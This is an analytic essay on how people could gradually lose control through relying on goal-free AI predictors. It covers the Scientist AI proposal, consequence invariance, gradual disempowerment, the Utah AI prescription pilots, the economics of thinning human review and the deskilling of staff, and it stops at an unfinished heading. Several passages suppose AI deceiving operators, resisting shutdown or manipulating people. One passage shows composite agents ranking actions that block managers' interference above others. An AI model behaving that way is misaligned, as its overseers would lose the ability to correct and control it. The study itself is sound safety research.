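# Gradual loss of human control through AI tools that have no goals

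## Goal-free AI and gradual loss of control

Gradual loss of control, or gradual disempowerment, is a slow loss of human influence over the systems society depends on, chiefly the economy, the state and culture, without a sudden seizure of power. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) contrast it with an older scenario in which an AI system with its own aims outwits the people in charge of it. Both ideas usually concern AI that acts in the world. A narrower question is whether people could lose control merely by relying on AI that has no aims and only predicts and advises.

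A regional bank shows what that might look like. Six employees decide which small firms get loans, using a program that gives the probability that each applicant will repay. They lend whenever the probability reaches 90%, and about nine in ten of the firms given a 90% probability do repay. Nobody in the office could have produced such a forecast or can check one before the loan falls due. The program has no goals, and it would give the same number whoever stood to gain. The staff still sign every decision and could lawfully sign a different one. It is harder to say whether they still control the bank's lending, and the same doubt applies to a ministry or a whole economy that works this way.

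### What makes a system an agent

AI without goals is a serious engineering proposal. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) define an agent as something that acts to achieve goals, and divide agency into three properties, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the range of actions by which a system can affect the world. A bathroom scale, an example from Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues in *The Scientist AI*, can only display a weight, whereas a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another when all else is equal, as a chess engine prefers winning to losing.

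Bengio and colleagues hold that an evenly scored classifier has no goal and that one trained with double weight on a class has a preference, even though both only output numbers. Suppose the loan program is scored in training by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. If a firm's true chance of repaying is $p$ and the program reports $q$, the expected score is $p\log q+(1-p)\log(1-q)$, which is highest at $q=p$. If the developer counts repayments double, the best report becomes $q=2p/(1+p)$, so a firm with an even chance of repaying gets 67%.

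A language model that has only learned the statistics of human text also has no goal on this account, though a prompt can make it imitate someone who has one. Developers usually then reward the model for answers that people approve of, which gives it a goal, so most chat assistants now in use are not goal-free.

Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs all three properties to pose the dangers they describe, such as deceiving its operators or resisting shutdown. They argue that removing any one of the properties would prevent most of the ways people could lose control to the machine. But those dangers all come from machines that pursue goals, so the claim leaves open whether people would keep control of a bank or a country whose AI systems have no goals.

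Affordances are also harder to limit than they look. The loan program can only print a number, but the bank's staff move money according to that number. Bengio and colleagues similarly note that an AI system inside a sealed computer still has some affordances, because it can affect the people who operate it. They worry that such a system could manipulate its operators, but the loan program affects what the staff do without any manipulation.

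Their proposed alternative to agents, the Scientist AI, has two parts. A world model generates causal theories $T$ that might explain the data $D$, and weights each by Bayes's rule, in proportion to how plausible the theory was beforehand and how well it accounts for the data. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

$$P(Y\mid X,D)=\sum_T P(Y\mid X,T)\,P(T\mid D).$$

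Here $X$ is the question with its context and $Y$ is a possible answer. Each query has exactly one correct probability, so an ideal system cannot choose an answer for the effect it will have. A real system only approximates that probability. The system also keeps no memory between queries. The authors want it to help human scientists, screen the actions of less trustworthy AI agents, and assist research on safer AI. They add that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do and carrying out the answers.

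### Consequence invariance and what it leaves out

A system that is asked only for probabilities could still have a goal, because training could put one there. Suppose the supplier of the loan program tries out twenty versions each year and keeps the one whose client banks make the most money. This selection favours versions whose errors happen to push lenders towards more profitable decisions. After enough rounds, the program would be steering the banks even though nobody had asked for that.

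LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit where Yoshua Bengio is scientific director, has built a safety case around closing this route. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, require consequence invariance: training never rewards a predictor for what happens as a result of its predictions. The ban covers the training objective, the rule that updates the system and the choice of which version to keep. It applies to effects that someone predicts or hopes for as well as to real ones. The predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, and the outcomes of past loans may enter the data for a later version as plain records. (The forum post *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes a similar property under the name "consequence-blind".)

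The paper also gives a formal version of this idea, as a symmetry. If we swap the labels of possible futures that look equally likely in advance, leaving the past unchanged, a process that favours no outcome should behave the same way. In one example, a marker moves one step left or right along a number line at each turn, and the published forecast itself shifts the odds. Let $b(z)$ be the amount by which the forecast probability of a step right, from position $z$, exceeds one half. The symmetry between left and right requires $b(-z)=-b(z)$. This rules out a predictor that steers the marker towards +5, because it would have to push right at both −3 and +3. As Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, the equation still allows steering towards zero, which stays in place when left and right are swapped. They prove that the exact Bayesian answer has the symmetry. They require only that the training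 process respect the symmetry at each step, since a partly trained predictor will make lopsided errors anyway.

On this basis they bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose answers, even after a safety filter, raise the odds of some specified harm too far:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous})\le C\times R.$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones of similar accuracy, and $C$ is the factor by which training can multiply that share. The case for a small $R$ is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot must wrongly pass 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be $10^{-20000}$. This number only illustrates the argument, because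 the theorem does not assume independence and nobody can compute $C$ or $R$ directly.

The paper explicitly limits its argument to hidden goals inside the predictor. The argument does not cover people who misuse an honest predictor, honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power, or the safety of larger agentic systems built around the predictor. It also does not show that the guarantee holds when several predictors interact. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, likewise presents the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions.

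For gradual loss of control, the more telling gap is that the safety filter evaluates answers one at a time. It measures how much releasing an answer, compared with withholding it, would raise the log-odds of the harm, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Suppose, for illustration, that each answer adds one millionth and that the increases sum. No sensible threshold would stop any of these answers, but ten million of them add 10, which raises the chance of harm from 1% to more than 99%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many acceptable answers could combine into a larger effect, and that whoever deploys the system must check or assume that they do not. One remedy they mention is a fixed risk budget shared among the answers. That requires somebody to have named the harm in advance, and "the staff no longer control the lending" is difficult to define as an event. Fornasiere and colleagues touch on the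 same problem in a footnote, citing the effect of recommendation algorithms on public debate and ecosystems that collapse under changes that each looked minor.

### The thesis of gradual disempowerment

The fullest statement of how small changes could add up comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their argument has six claims:

1. Large societal systems such as governments and markets broadly produce what people want, though nothing in their nature guarantees it.
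2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate action, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly just because the systems depend on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need less human labour and thought, both kinds of control weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may follow those rewards more effectively than people do and widen the gap.
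5. The systems affect one another, so trouble spreads. A company can turn economic power into favourable laws, for instance, and the laws into more economic power.
6. If the systems drift far enough, especially together, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. People exercise explicit control when they vote, boycott, strike or choose what to buy. Implicit control comes from being needed. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them educated and productive, and one that needs soldiers is limited in how badly it can treat their families. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states funded by oil depend less on their citizens and can listen to them less. They also note that wages have made up around 60% of American output for over a century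 and that consumer spending makes up about 70%, so people do most of the producing and decide most of what is worth producing. They suggest that implicit control is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

This distinction makes the thesis relevant to tools, because advice alone can gradually weaken implicit control while leaving every explicit power in place. The loan officers still have their formal powers, but the bank now needs only their signature, not their judgement. When it did need their judgement, an officer who thought a rule foolish could insist on visiting the firm or argue with head office from knowledge that head office lacked.

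Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people lose influence but stay well off. The economy grows, perhaps quickly, and people live comfortably on investments or state payments, but they decide less and less of what the economy does. Elections continue and public services improve, but citizens have little influence over how they are governed. For culture, the researchers draw a comparison with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and communication flourish with modern tools while their cultures remain marginal within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even their basic needs. Necessities become unaffordable in a rich economy, or the law becomes too complex for anyone to navigate without a machine. The researchers compare people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm.

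Neither degree has to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could end or disable civilisation, says disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. For example, a bank that could rehire experienced lenders within a year is better placed to regain influence than one that could find none to hire. The paper also notes that judging how much influence people have involves a value judgement about which kinds matter. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions gradual scenarios such as this one because they assume uninterrupted technical progress.

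Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the process could happen without any "agentic action by AIs", simply because people and institutions follow their local incentives. Several of their steps nonetheless describe AI that earns, owns or optimises. With goal-free tools, these need rebuilding or have to go:

- AI workers replace human ones, and the income that used to reach households as wages stops reaching them.
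- AI takes over the work of soldiers and police, who could have refused an order.
- States come to live on taxes from AI profits and lose their reason to look after citizens.
- AI systems command a growing share of the economy's resources, and markets turn to serving them.
- Some AI systems in effect own themselves.
- AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials.
- AI systems pursue existing bad incentives harder than people do, and collect the rewards.
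- AI systems become an audience for culture, which drifts towards whatever machines find easy to understand and pass on.
- Networks of AI systems shape content to exploit human weaknesses for ends that have nothing to do with human welfare.

Other steps apply unchanged to AI without goals. In one, politicians still pass the laws but ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law says. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, argues that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents, which is a reason to expect cases like this early. If those teams win because they are more efficient, and their work expresses different values from those of people working alone, important work could drift away from human values even while people are still involved in all of it.

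### Ground rules

We can test what advice alone can do by assuming that the tools have every virtue their designers hope for. The AI is honest in the LawZero paper's sense, meaning that it reports what the evidence supports and never slants an answer to achieve an effect. It is calibrated, so about 70% of the events to which it assigns a 70% probability happen, though it can still be wrong about a particular firm. Its training satisfies consequence invariance. These assumptions are generous, and Fornasiere and colleagues describe their own system as a work in progress with much left to do. But if people lose control even under these assumptions, the cause is not a scheming AI, and making the AI more honest will not help.

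The idealisation "goal-free" applies only to the tool. The people and institutions that use it have their own goals. The bank wants profit, the minister wants to win the next election, and the loan officer wants to finish work on time. Somebody always chooses which question to ask, where to set the threshold and what to do with the answer, and that person's aims may be selfish or short-sighted.

The remaining rule concerns rankings, since much advice is a list with the best option on top. A forecast counts as goal-free, and so does a ranking by a criterion that the user supplies. A list of applicants ordered by their probability of repaying is only a sorted set of forecasts. So is a list of policies ordered by their expected effect on unemployment, provided that the minister chose unemployment as the criterion. A news feed trained to keep people scrolling is not goal-free, because it was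 rewarded for its effect on the reader. The case is harder when the bank dismisses its six lenders and has a few lines of fixed code lend to whoever tops the list. The forecaster is still goal-free, but the whole system now acts in the world to pursue the bank's criterion, and a bank whose rivals have already done this has a reason to do the same.

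## Competition and the handing over of decisions

The bank could go from six lenders to a few lines of code without anybody deciding to give up control. This would happen through delegation, which means letting a tool's recommendation settle a decision that a person formally still makes. At first the lenders read the program's probability alongside the accounts and whatever they know about the firm. Once a few hundred loans have fallen due, head office compares the records and finds that the program did better than the lenders, even on the files where they disagreed with it. Reading every file now seems slow and expensive. The manager asks for a full reading of one file in ten, chosen at random, and the lenders sign the rest as they arrive. The program's recommendation now settles most loans, although under the bank's rules a lender still decides each one.

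### Prescriptions in Utah

Two pilot schemes in Utah follow much the same course, but deliberately and under a regulator's supervision. In autumn 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, started offering adults in the state an app that prescribes acne treatments. The patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and the software picks from a fixed set of topical treatments. The scheme excludes severe acne.

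According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), two physicians independently approve every prescription in the first stage, which covers the first 100 patients, before the patient gets it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus any case with a side effect or an escalation. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives shorter intervals, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third.

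To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so physicians could stop reviewing every case after about three months. Treatment starts at $4.99 a month, which seems too little to pay physicians to read every case for long.

The company proposed this schedule and the state agreed to it; competition did not set it. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets a twelve-month term and bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm.

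The 95% target measures how often the physicians and the app agree, but it doesn't show who is right when they disagree. An earlier Utah pilot offers some evidence. A company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician asked for more information, and a second physician then reviewed the file. At least one of the two found renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, so the second physician agreed with only about a third of the requests for more information.

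These numbers come from a small sample that Doctronic's own physicians reviewed, and asking for more information is milder than refusing. Still, the numbers fit the summary in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, which says that clinicians agreed with the system about as often as they agreed with each other.

Physicians also review a smaller share of cases as this pilot proceeds. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) describes physicians checking every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy in the first phase, and soon after it is issued in the second. According to Healthesystems' summary of the contract, the first phase covers 250 patients and the second covers the next 1,000, after which physicians review 5–10% of cases each month. Fierce Healthcare reports that this sampling starts one phase earlier. The physicians'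 corrections may also reduce the need for physicians. The reviewing physicians judged 31% of the system's refusals to be overly cautious, and a co-founder said that the company could "tune the system" to approve more.

### When review is worth having

Whether thinning is a mistake depends on how the reviewer compares with the tool, and the standard rises quickly as the tool improves. Suppose that each decision has two options, one of them right, and that the tool picks the right one with probability $a$. A reviewer may override the tool, meaning reject its recommendation and take the other option. The reviewer catches a share $d$ of the tool's errors and wrongly overrides a share $f$ of its correct answers. With review, the share of right decisions is

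$$a(1-f)+(1-a)d.$$

This exceeds $a$ only if

$$\frac{d}{f}>\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

The right-hand side is 4 for a tool that is right 80% of the time, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. A tool that is right on 99% of 10,000 loan files makes 100 errors. Even a lender who catches 60 of them must wrongly overrule fewer than 60 of the 9,900 sound recommendations for review to improve accuracy. In other words, most overrides must be right. If the second opinions in the Doctronic pilot were correct, and if every objection had been a refusal, the first physicians would not have met this condition.

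Accuracy is not the only thing at stake, because some errors cost more than others. Let an error by the tool cost $L$, a wrongful override cost $M$, and the reading of a file cost $c$. Review then pays if

$$(1-a)\,d\,L>a\,f\,M+c.$$

If a harmful renewal does a hundred times the damage of a needless delay, physicians can be wrong in most of their objections and still prevent more harm than they cause. But as a tool becomes more accurate, each error that human reviewers catch costs more to find. Suppose a loan officer reviews a tool's decisions for $30 a file, catches 60% of its errors and never overrides a correct decision. Each error caught then costs the bank $1,000 when the tool is right 95% of the time, $5,000 at 99% and $50,000 at 99.9%. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites a related result from a 2025 model by Bastani and Cachon. As AI becomes more reliable,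 motivating people to stay vigilant becomes so expensive that a firm may prefer less reliable AI.

Law can change the outcome through $L$. Utah keeps Nolla liable for harm, which gives the company its own reason to keep paying physicians.

A calibrated tool also lets a bank cut review selectively. The figure $a$ is an average, but the program reports its confidence on each file. Where it gives 60%, a lender needs a ratio of only 1.5, so the bank should send the doubtful files to its reviewers and let the others through. Reviewers don't need to look at everything in a case either. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) covers evaluations in which people could judge ten aspects of each case. Asking them about two well-chosen aspects recovered 92–96% of the improvement that full human review brought over AI alone, or 86–94% on a stricter test. Results like these make partial review look worthwhile,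 but they also give managers a respectable reason to cut most of the reviewing hours.

This reasoning assumes that the bank knows $a$, $d$ and $f$, which it may not. When a lender refuses a firm that the program would have accepted, nobody finds out whether the firm would have repaid. Singh and colleagues cite work by de Véricourt and Gürkan (2026) on this verification bias, which can keep the people supervising a machine from ever learning whether it outperforms their own judgement. So head office may believe the program is better without being able to check, or fail for years to notice that it is.

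A more serious limitation for human control is that the calculation assumes the bank's criterion gives the right answer. Suppose a lender turns down a firm that would certainly repay, because the firm is poisoning the river. By the bank's criterion, that is a wrongful override, and it is counted in $f$ along with the careless ones. A bank that judges its lenders by this measure will eliminate ethical refusals as well as mistakes. The tool may predict repayment more accurately than the lenders do, but it doesn't assess whether repayment should decide who gets a loan.

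### Evidence from human–AI teams

Experiments suggest that reviewers often fall short of the standard even when everyone agrees on the right answer. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis, found that on average a person working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to improve results on tasks where people outperformed the AI and to worsen them where the AI outperformed people. As AI improves, more tasks move into the second group.

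Later work mostly supports this. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) reports an experiment on spotting lies, in which some participants saw the predictions of a model that was right 90% of the time. These participants were right 76% of the time. Since $a(1-f)+(1-a)d=0.76$ with $a=0.9$, they must have overridden at least 16% of the model's correct answers. Catching more errors could not have made up for this, because even a reviewer who caught every error would have had to keep $f$ below 11% to match the model's accuracy. Telling participants how accurate and how confident the model was did not bring them up to its accuracy.

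People also make the opposite mistake. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two likeliest answers to questions on which it had low confidence, the kind a sensible manager would send to a person. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong, so they rejected 23% of the good suggestions and 39% of the bad ones. Even if everyone who rejected a bad suggestion then found the right answer, overriding the model at those rates would raise accuracy only where the model was right less than about 63% of the time. In the experiment, only 29% of those who rejected a bad suggestion found the right answer.

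A study of court work is more encouraging. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not answered a lawsuit, and the court must first check that the claim meets a list of requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that people working alone did worse than the AI on every requirement but improved with its help. They caught most of its mistakes and gained more from accepting its correct recommendations than they lost from accepting wrong ones. This is a reason to give court staff the tool, but a court deciding whether it still needs staff for this work would have to compare the assisted staff with the AI alone.

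The accuracy of decisions made by people and AI together depends a good deal on how the two are combined. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) used ten datasets on which the AI was right 77% of the time. It compared giving people the AI's advice with having a person and the AI answer independently and a second person settle disagreements. The second method was more accurate. People who had already formed an opinion seldom gave it up for correct advice, whereas the second person tended to agree with the AI when it was right. People given advice were better at rejecting wrong answers, but wrong advice that contradicted them was uncommon. The drawback for the bank is that the more accurate method needs a lender on every file and another for each disagreement.

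A person working with an AI can be no better than the AI alone on individual decisions and still be more accurate on the totals. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) studied specialists who mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Specialists using AI typically did not beat the AI alone at marking individual events, but they frequently beat it on clinically important counts when they used a transparent version of the tool as a final quality check. According to the study, people also cope better with cases unlike the training data. This is probably the best argument for keeping human reviewers, but experiments on ordinary cases with known answers are badly suited to testing it.

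### Selection among firms

If review often costs a firm more than it is worth, some firms will drop it, while others will keep it out of caution or principle. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that maintain strict human oversight would probably be at a significant disadvantage to those that hand substantial control to AI, and might even become uncompetitive. How quickly they would lose ground depends on the size of the disadvantage.

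Let the firms that skip review start with 5% of the market and grow faster than the others by $g$ a year. The ratio of their share to everyone else's begins at 1/19 and grows as $e^{gt}$. They hold half the market when that ratio reaches 1, which takes

$$t=\frac{\ln 19}{g}\approx\frac{2.94}{g}$$

years. With an advantage of 5 percentage points that is about 59 years, and with 20 points about 15. Going from half the market to 95% takes as long again. So the same mechanism could be a slow drift that outlasts several generations of software, or something that happens within one career.

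Saving on reviewers' wages would not by itself produce a large $g$. A bank that keeps 10% of its revenue as profit and spends 1% on review would raise its profit by a tenth if it dropped review. If it grows by reinvesting profit, its growth might rise from 5% to 5.5% a year. That makes $g$ half a percentage point, and the takeover would need almost 600 years.

The advantage could be much larger where review limits how fast or how widely a firm can work. In high-frequency trading, an order that waits for a person arrives too late. A prescription service that needs a physician for each patient can expand only as fast as it finds physicians. Kulveit and colleagues stress that copying software costs only the computing, whereas human expertise takes years of training, and they expect investors to move capital towards firms that can scale by copying software. Employers also face payroll taxes and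 labour rules for people but not for programs. These are good reasons to think $g$ is positive, and large in some industries, but Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate it, and there seems to be no direct measurement of it.

Figures on AI adoption are a poor measure of how much firms gain by handing over decisions, though they set some bounds. US Census Bureau data that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) show that a quarter of American businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% use it daily. Neither survey distinguishes a firm that drafts emails with AI from one that lets it decide loans. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* is more relevant because it covers profits. Only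 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not risen. If most firms cannot yet see AI in their profits, the typical advantage from dropping human review must be small for now.

An average can hide a few industries where the advantage is already large, and competitive selection would start there. A company can also use AI very heavily and still review its output. Singh and colleagues note that about three-quarters of new code at Google comes from AI and that engineers still approve it, though the figure doesn't measure how closely they read it.

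The calculation omits two effects, one that speeds the spread of firms without reviewers and one that slows it. The first is imitation, since managers copy successful rivals long before those rivals drive them out of business. If copying spreads in proportion to contact between the two kinds of firm, it produces the same curve, but $g$ is now the speed of imitation, which could easily be 20 points or more. The second is that firms without reviewers sometimes suffer disasters that a reviewer would have prevented. If one in 25 of them each year makes an error that halves its business, the group loses 2% a year, enough to cancel a small advantage. These losses are easy to overlook because they are rare. A firm that has skipped review for five years without an accident looks prudent to its shareholders, even if it has only been lucky.

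### From predictor to agent

If competition rewards a bank for not having its staff read the files, it should also reward the bank for no longer requiring their signature. This leads to a serious objection to the whole scenario, which is that the AI will not stay goal-free for long because firms will connect predictors to software that acts on the predictions.

In a 2012 article that popularised the term "tool AI", Holden Karnofsky described a tool as a system that calculates which action would maximise some quantity and then presents the result to its user. Stuart Armstrong, in *Tools versus agents*, compares this with Karnofsky's definition of an agent, which makes the same calculation and then executes the action. On these definitions, the only difference is whether a person comes between the calculation and the action. In a 2016 essay, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that economic incentives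 would push people from tools to agents, since an AI that can take actions gets more done, and does it better and faster.

The Scientist AI is open to the same conversion, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, because a short program can keep asking it what to do. At each step $t$ the program lists the available actions, asks the predictor how likely each is to bring about an outcome $G$, and carries out the best:

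$$x_t=\arg\max_x P(G\mid x,h_t,D).$$

Here $x$ is a possible action, $D$ is the predictor's data, and $h_t$ is a log of past actions and their results. The predictor keeps no memory between queries, so the program supplies one by adding the log to every new question. Together, the goal-free predictor and the fixed code that carries out its top-ranked recommendation have all three ingredients of agency in Bengio and colleagues' definition. The intelligence comes from the predictor, the affordances from whatever the code can operate, and the goal from whoever wrote $G$. Nolla's app arguably comes close to this once it issues prescriptions directly, though its range of actions is narrow.

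Steve Byrnes offers the fullest reply in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*, where an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. He gave the post a low confidence rating at the time, and in 2022 added that it contained errors and no longer reflected his thinking, but several of its arguments hold up without his endorsement. One is that an oracle too weak for people's needs can help them design a stronger one, or a safe agent. Another is that competition is not a problem specific to oracles. Byrnes argues that any safe design will face a more powerful and less safe rival, so people will eventually have to agree on a stopping point, and the oracle is a good one because it already provides much of the benefit.

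Byrnes goes further and argues that oracles would make such an agreement easier. A rogue employee could easily strip the restraints from a well-behaved agent, but turning an oracle into a free-roaming agent would take more work, though he concedes it might not be much more. Inspectors would also have at least a chance of verifying a rule that advanced AI may only put pixels on a screen, while a rule limiting an agent's impact would be blurry. His last argument, which he says he dislikes, is that oracles may need to last only until better ideas replace them.

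Readers of the post objected that people who remain technically in the loop may make little practical difference. This objection matters more here than it did to Byrnes. The bank's program already complies fully with the pixel rule, and so would a national economy in which clerks typed the top line of the screen into another machine. The rule could keep AI from acting by itself, but it would not stop people from handing their decisions to it.

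The objection is a good forecast for many industries, particularly fast-moving ones, but it isn't a reason to ignore goal-free tools. Where the law or an insurer requires a person's signature, the predictor may stay a predictor for a long time. Elsewhere, the composite system will probably replace it, so it matters how much of the predictor's safety the new system keeps.

### What a composite system inherits

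Some of the predictor's safety remains when it is used to pursue a goal. Its forecasts are still honest, and it has no hidden purpose that they could serve. The goal is written in a few lines that a manager can read and change, which is rarely true of an agent that acquired its goals through training on rewards. If the manager replaced the goal, nothing in the predictor would favour keeping the old one.

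The code, however, selects actions for their effects. Suppose the bank asks for the actions that maximise profit over ten years and lets the code send contracts and move money. If interference by managers would lower profit, an accurate ranking will place actions that prevent interference above similar actions that do not. The predictor has answered correctly and without bias, but the code has turned its answer into conduct that people would call power-seeking in an ordinary agent. Code that can only accept or refuse a loan, and looks only as far as the repayment date, has far less opportunity for such conduct. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest narrowing an agent's range of actions and shortening the period over which it can plan. Competitive pressure gives firms reasons to let agents take more kinds of action and plan further ahead.

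Armstrong describes a subtler effect, which requires no code. Most plans work better if a capable AI supervises them, so ranking plans by their chance of success will favour those that bring the user back to the AI for more advice. In his phrase, the plans "will have preferences for using the AI" even if the AI has none. Some of his other fears, such as a tool that composes irresistible plans so that people will adopt them, depend on the tool choosing its answers for their effect, which consequence invariance is meant to prevent. This effect does not depend on such choices and would arise even with a perfectly honest tool, because the advice to keep consulting the AI would be correct.

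Calibration can also weaken when forecasts are used to choose actions. A real predictor may be well calibrated on the questions its makers tested and still be overconfident about the option it ranks first in a long list, since an option often ranks first partly because the predictor overrated it. If 100 options each have an even chance of success, and the estimates are typically off by 5 points in either direction, the highest estimate will be around 62 or 63%. An exact Bayesian predictor would avoid this error, but no real system is exact. The risk is small for a person who receives one forecast at a time, but the error arises constantly in code that searches thousands of options for the best one.

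Consequence invariance covers how the predictor was trained, not what its owner does with it afterwards. A bank could run twenty versions of the code around the predictor, each with a slightly different criterion, and keep the most profitable. The predictor would be unchanged, but the system as a whole would still evolve towards whatever earns money, including by means nobody had thought to forbid. A second predictor could screen the code's actions for harm, as Bengio and colleagues propose for agents in general. But somebody has to choose how much risk it lets through, and a bank that sets a strict limit will turn down business that its rivals accept.

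Even a composite system does not automatically disempower people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that delegation does not disempower people as long as they keep effective decision rights, alternatives to the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The bank's directors can still rewrite the criterion or switch suppliers at short notice. They can also bring back human review if they can afford it while their rivals do without it, and if they can still find people who know how to judge a loan.

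## How relying on AI advice weakens skills

The bank's six lenders learned to judge loans by reading accounts, visiting firms and finding out a year or two later which of their decisions were bad. Once the program decides most loan applications, the lenders get much less of this practice, but the bank's results stay good because the program is good. The lenders' own ability matters only when the program is down or has to assess a kind of borrower it has not handled before, so if that ability has faded, the bank finds out only when it needs it.

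The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. As Singh and colleagues summarise it, more reliable systems leave their operators less able to step in when something fails. The cases left for people also tend to be hard, since a good tool has already dealt with the easy ones. So a lender who takes over from the tool needs more skill than before, despite having had less practice.

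Relying on AI advice can weaken people's skills even if the AI has no goals. People get less practice whether a forecasting tool's advice is honest or dishonest, and they get even less as the tool improves, because they have fewer reasons to do the work themselves. Lenders who still review the doubtful loan applications get some practice, but newcomers who see only those applications miss the easy ones that beginners usually learn from.

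### Deskilling and never-skilling

Deskilling means losing an ability through lack of unassisted practice. Never-skilling means that newcomers fail to acquire an ability because a tool did the work they would have learned from. Something like never-skilling happened in surgery before generative AI existed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) recounts research by Beane (2019) on surgical robots. The robots put the expert surgeon in control at a console and made the trainee's help less necessary. The approved ways of learning surgery stopped working, although some trainees found other ways to learn.

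Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process-Constituted Intelligence* that people build an ability by attempting something, failing and revising, and that nobody learns to prove theorems by reading finished proofs. Similarly, a junior lender who reads the program's excellent forecasts all day is unlikely to learn to make good forecasts.

Deskilling could happen within months, whereas never-skilling takes decades to remove the skilled people from a profession. Suppose lenders work for thirty years, their ages are evenly spread, and the bank stops training new ones to judge loans. A third of the people who can judge a loan will have left after ten years, and all of them after thirty. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) argues that this applies to the whole workforce, because today's productivity gains come mainly from experts who formed their judgement before AI, while firms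 are hiring fewer of the juniors who would replace them. Never-skilling is also harder to repair, because a lender who is out of practice can retrain with a colleague's help, but an office where nobody ever learned to judge loans has nobody who can teach it.

Some parts of a skill fade faster than others. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) considers aviation the best-established example. It cites Casner and colleagues (2014), who found that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. If lending is similar, the bank's staff will still be able to calculate a debt ratio long after they have stopped noticing which firms are in trouble, so a test of routine procedures would not detect the loss.

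### The colonoscopy study

The most discussed evidence that AI causes deskilling comes from doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI at four Polish centres, some before the centres introduced AI to help find adenomas and some after. The share in which the doctor found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If this reflects lost skill, about one patient in every 17 had an adenoma that the doctors missed but would previously have found.

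If the procedures were independent and split evenly before and after, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in a hundred. But only 19 doctors performed all the procedures, so a change in a few doctors' habits could move the average.

Margondai and colleagues set out more serious objections that critics have raised. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect detection rates. The researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the instrument, so hurried examinations could explain some of the drop. The number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. An earlier randomised trial also found that this class of AI did not improve detection, so it is less clear why doctors would have come to depend on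 it.

Advanced growths are rarer, so a study of this size could easily miss a decline in finding them. This weakens the objection about secondary outcomes, but the objection about patients is harder to answer. The study is a good reason to look for deskilling among doctors, but six percentage points is not a usable estimate of the size of the effect.

### Experiments on learning and persistence

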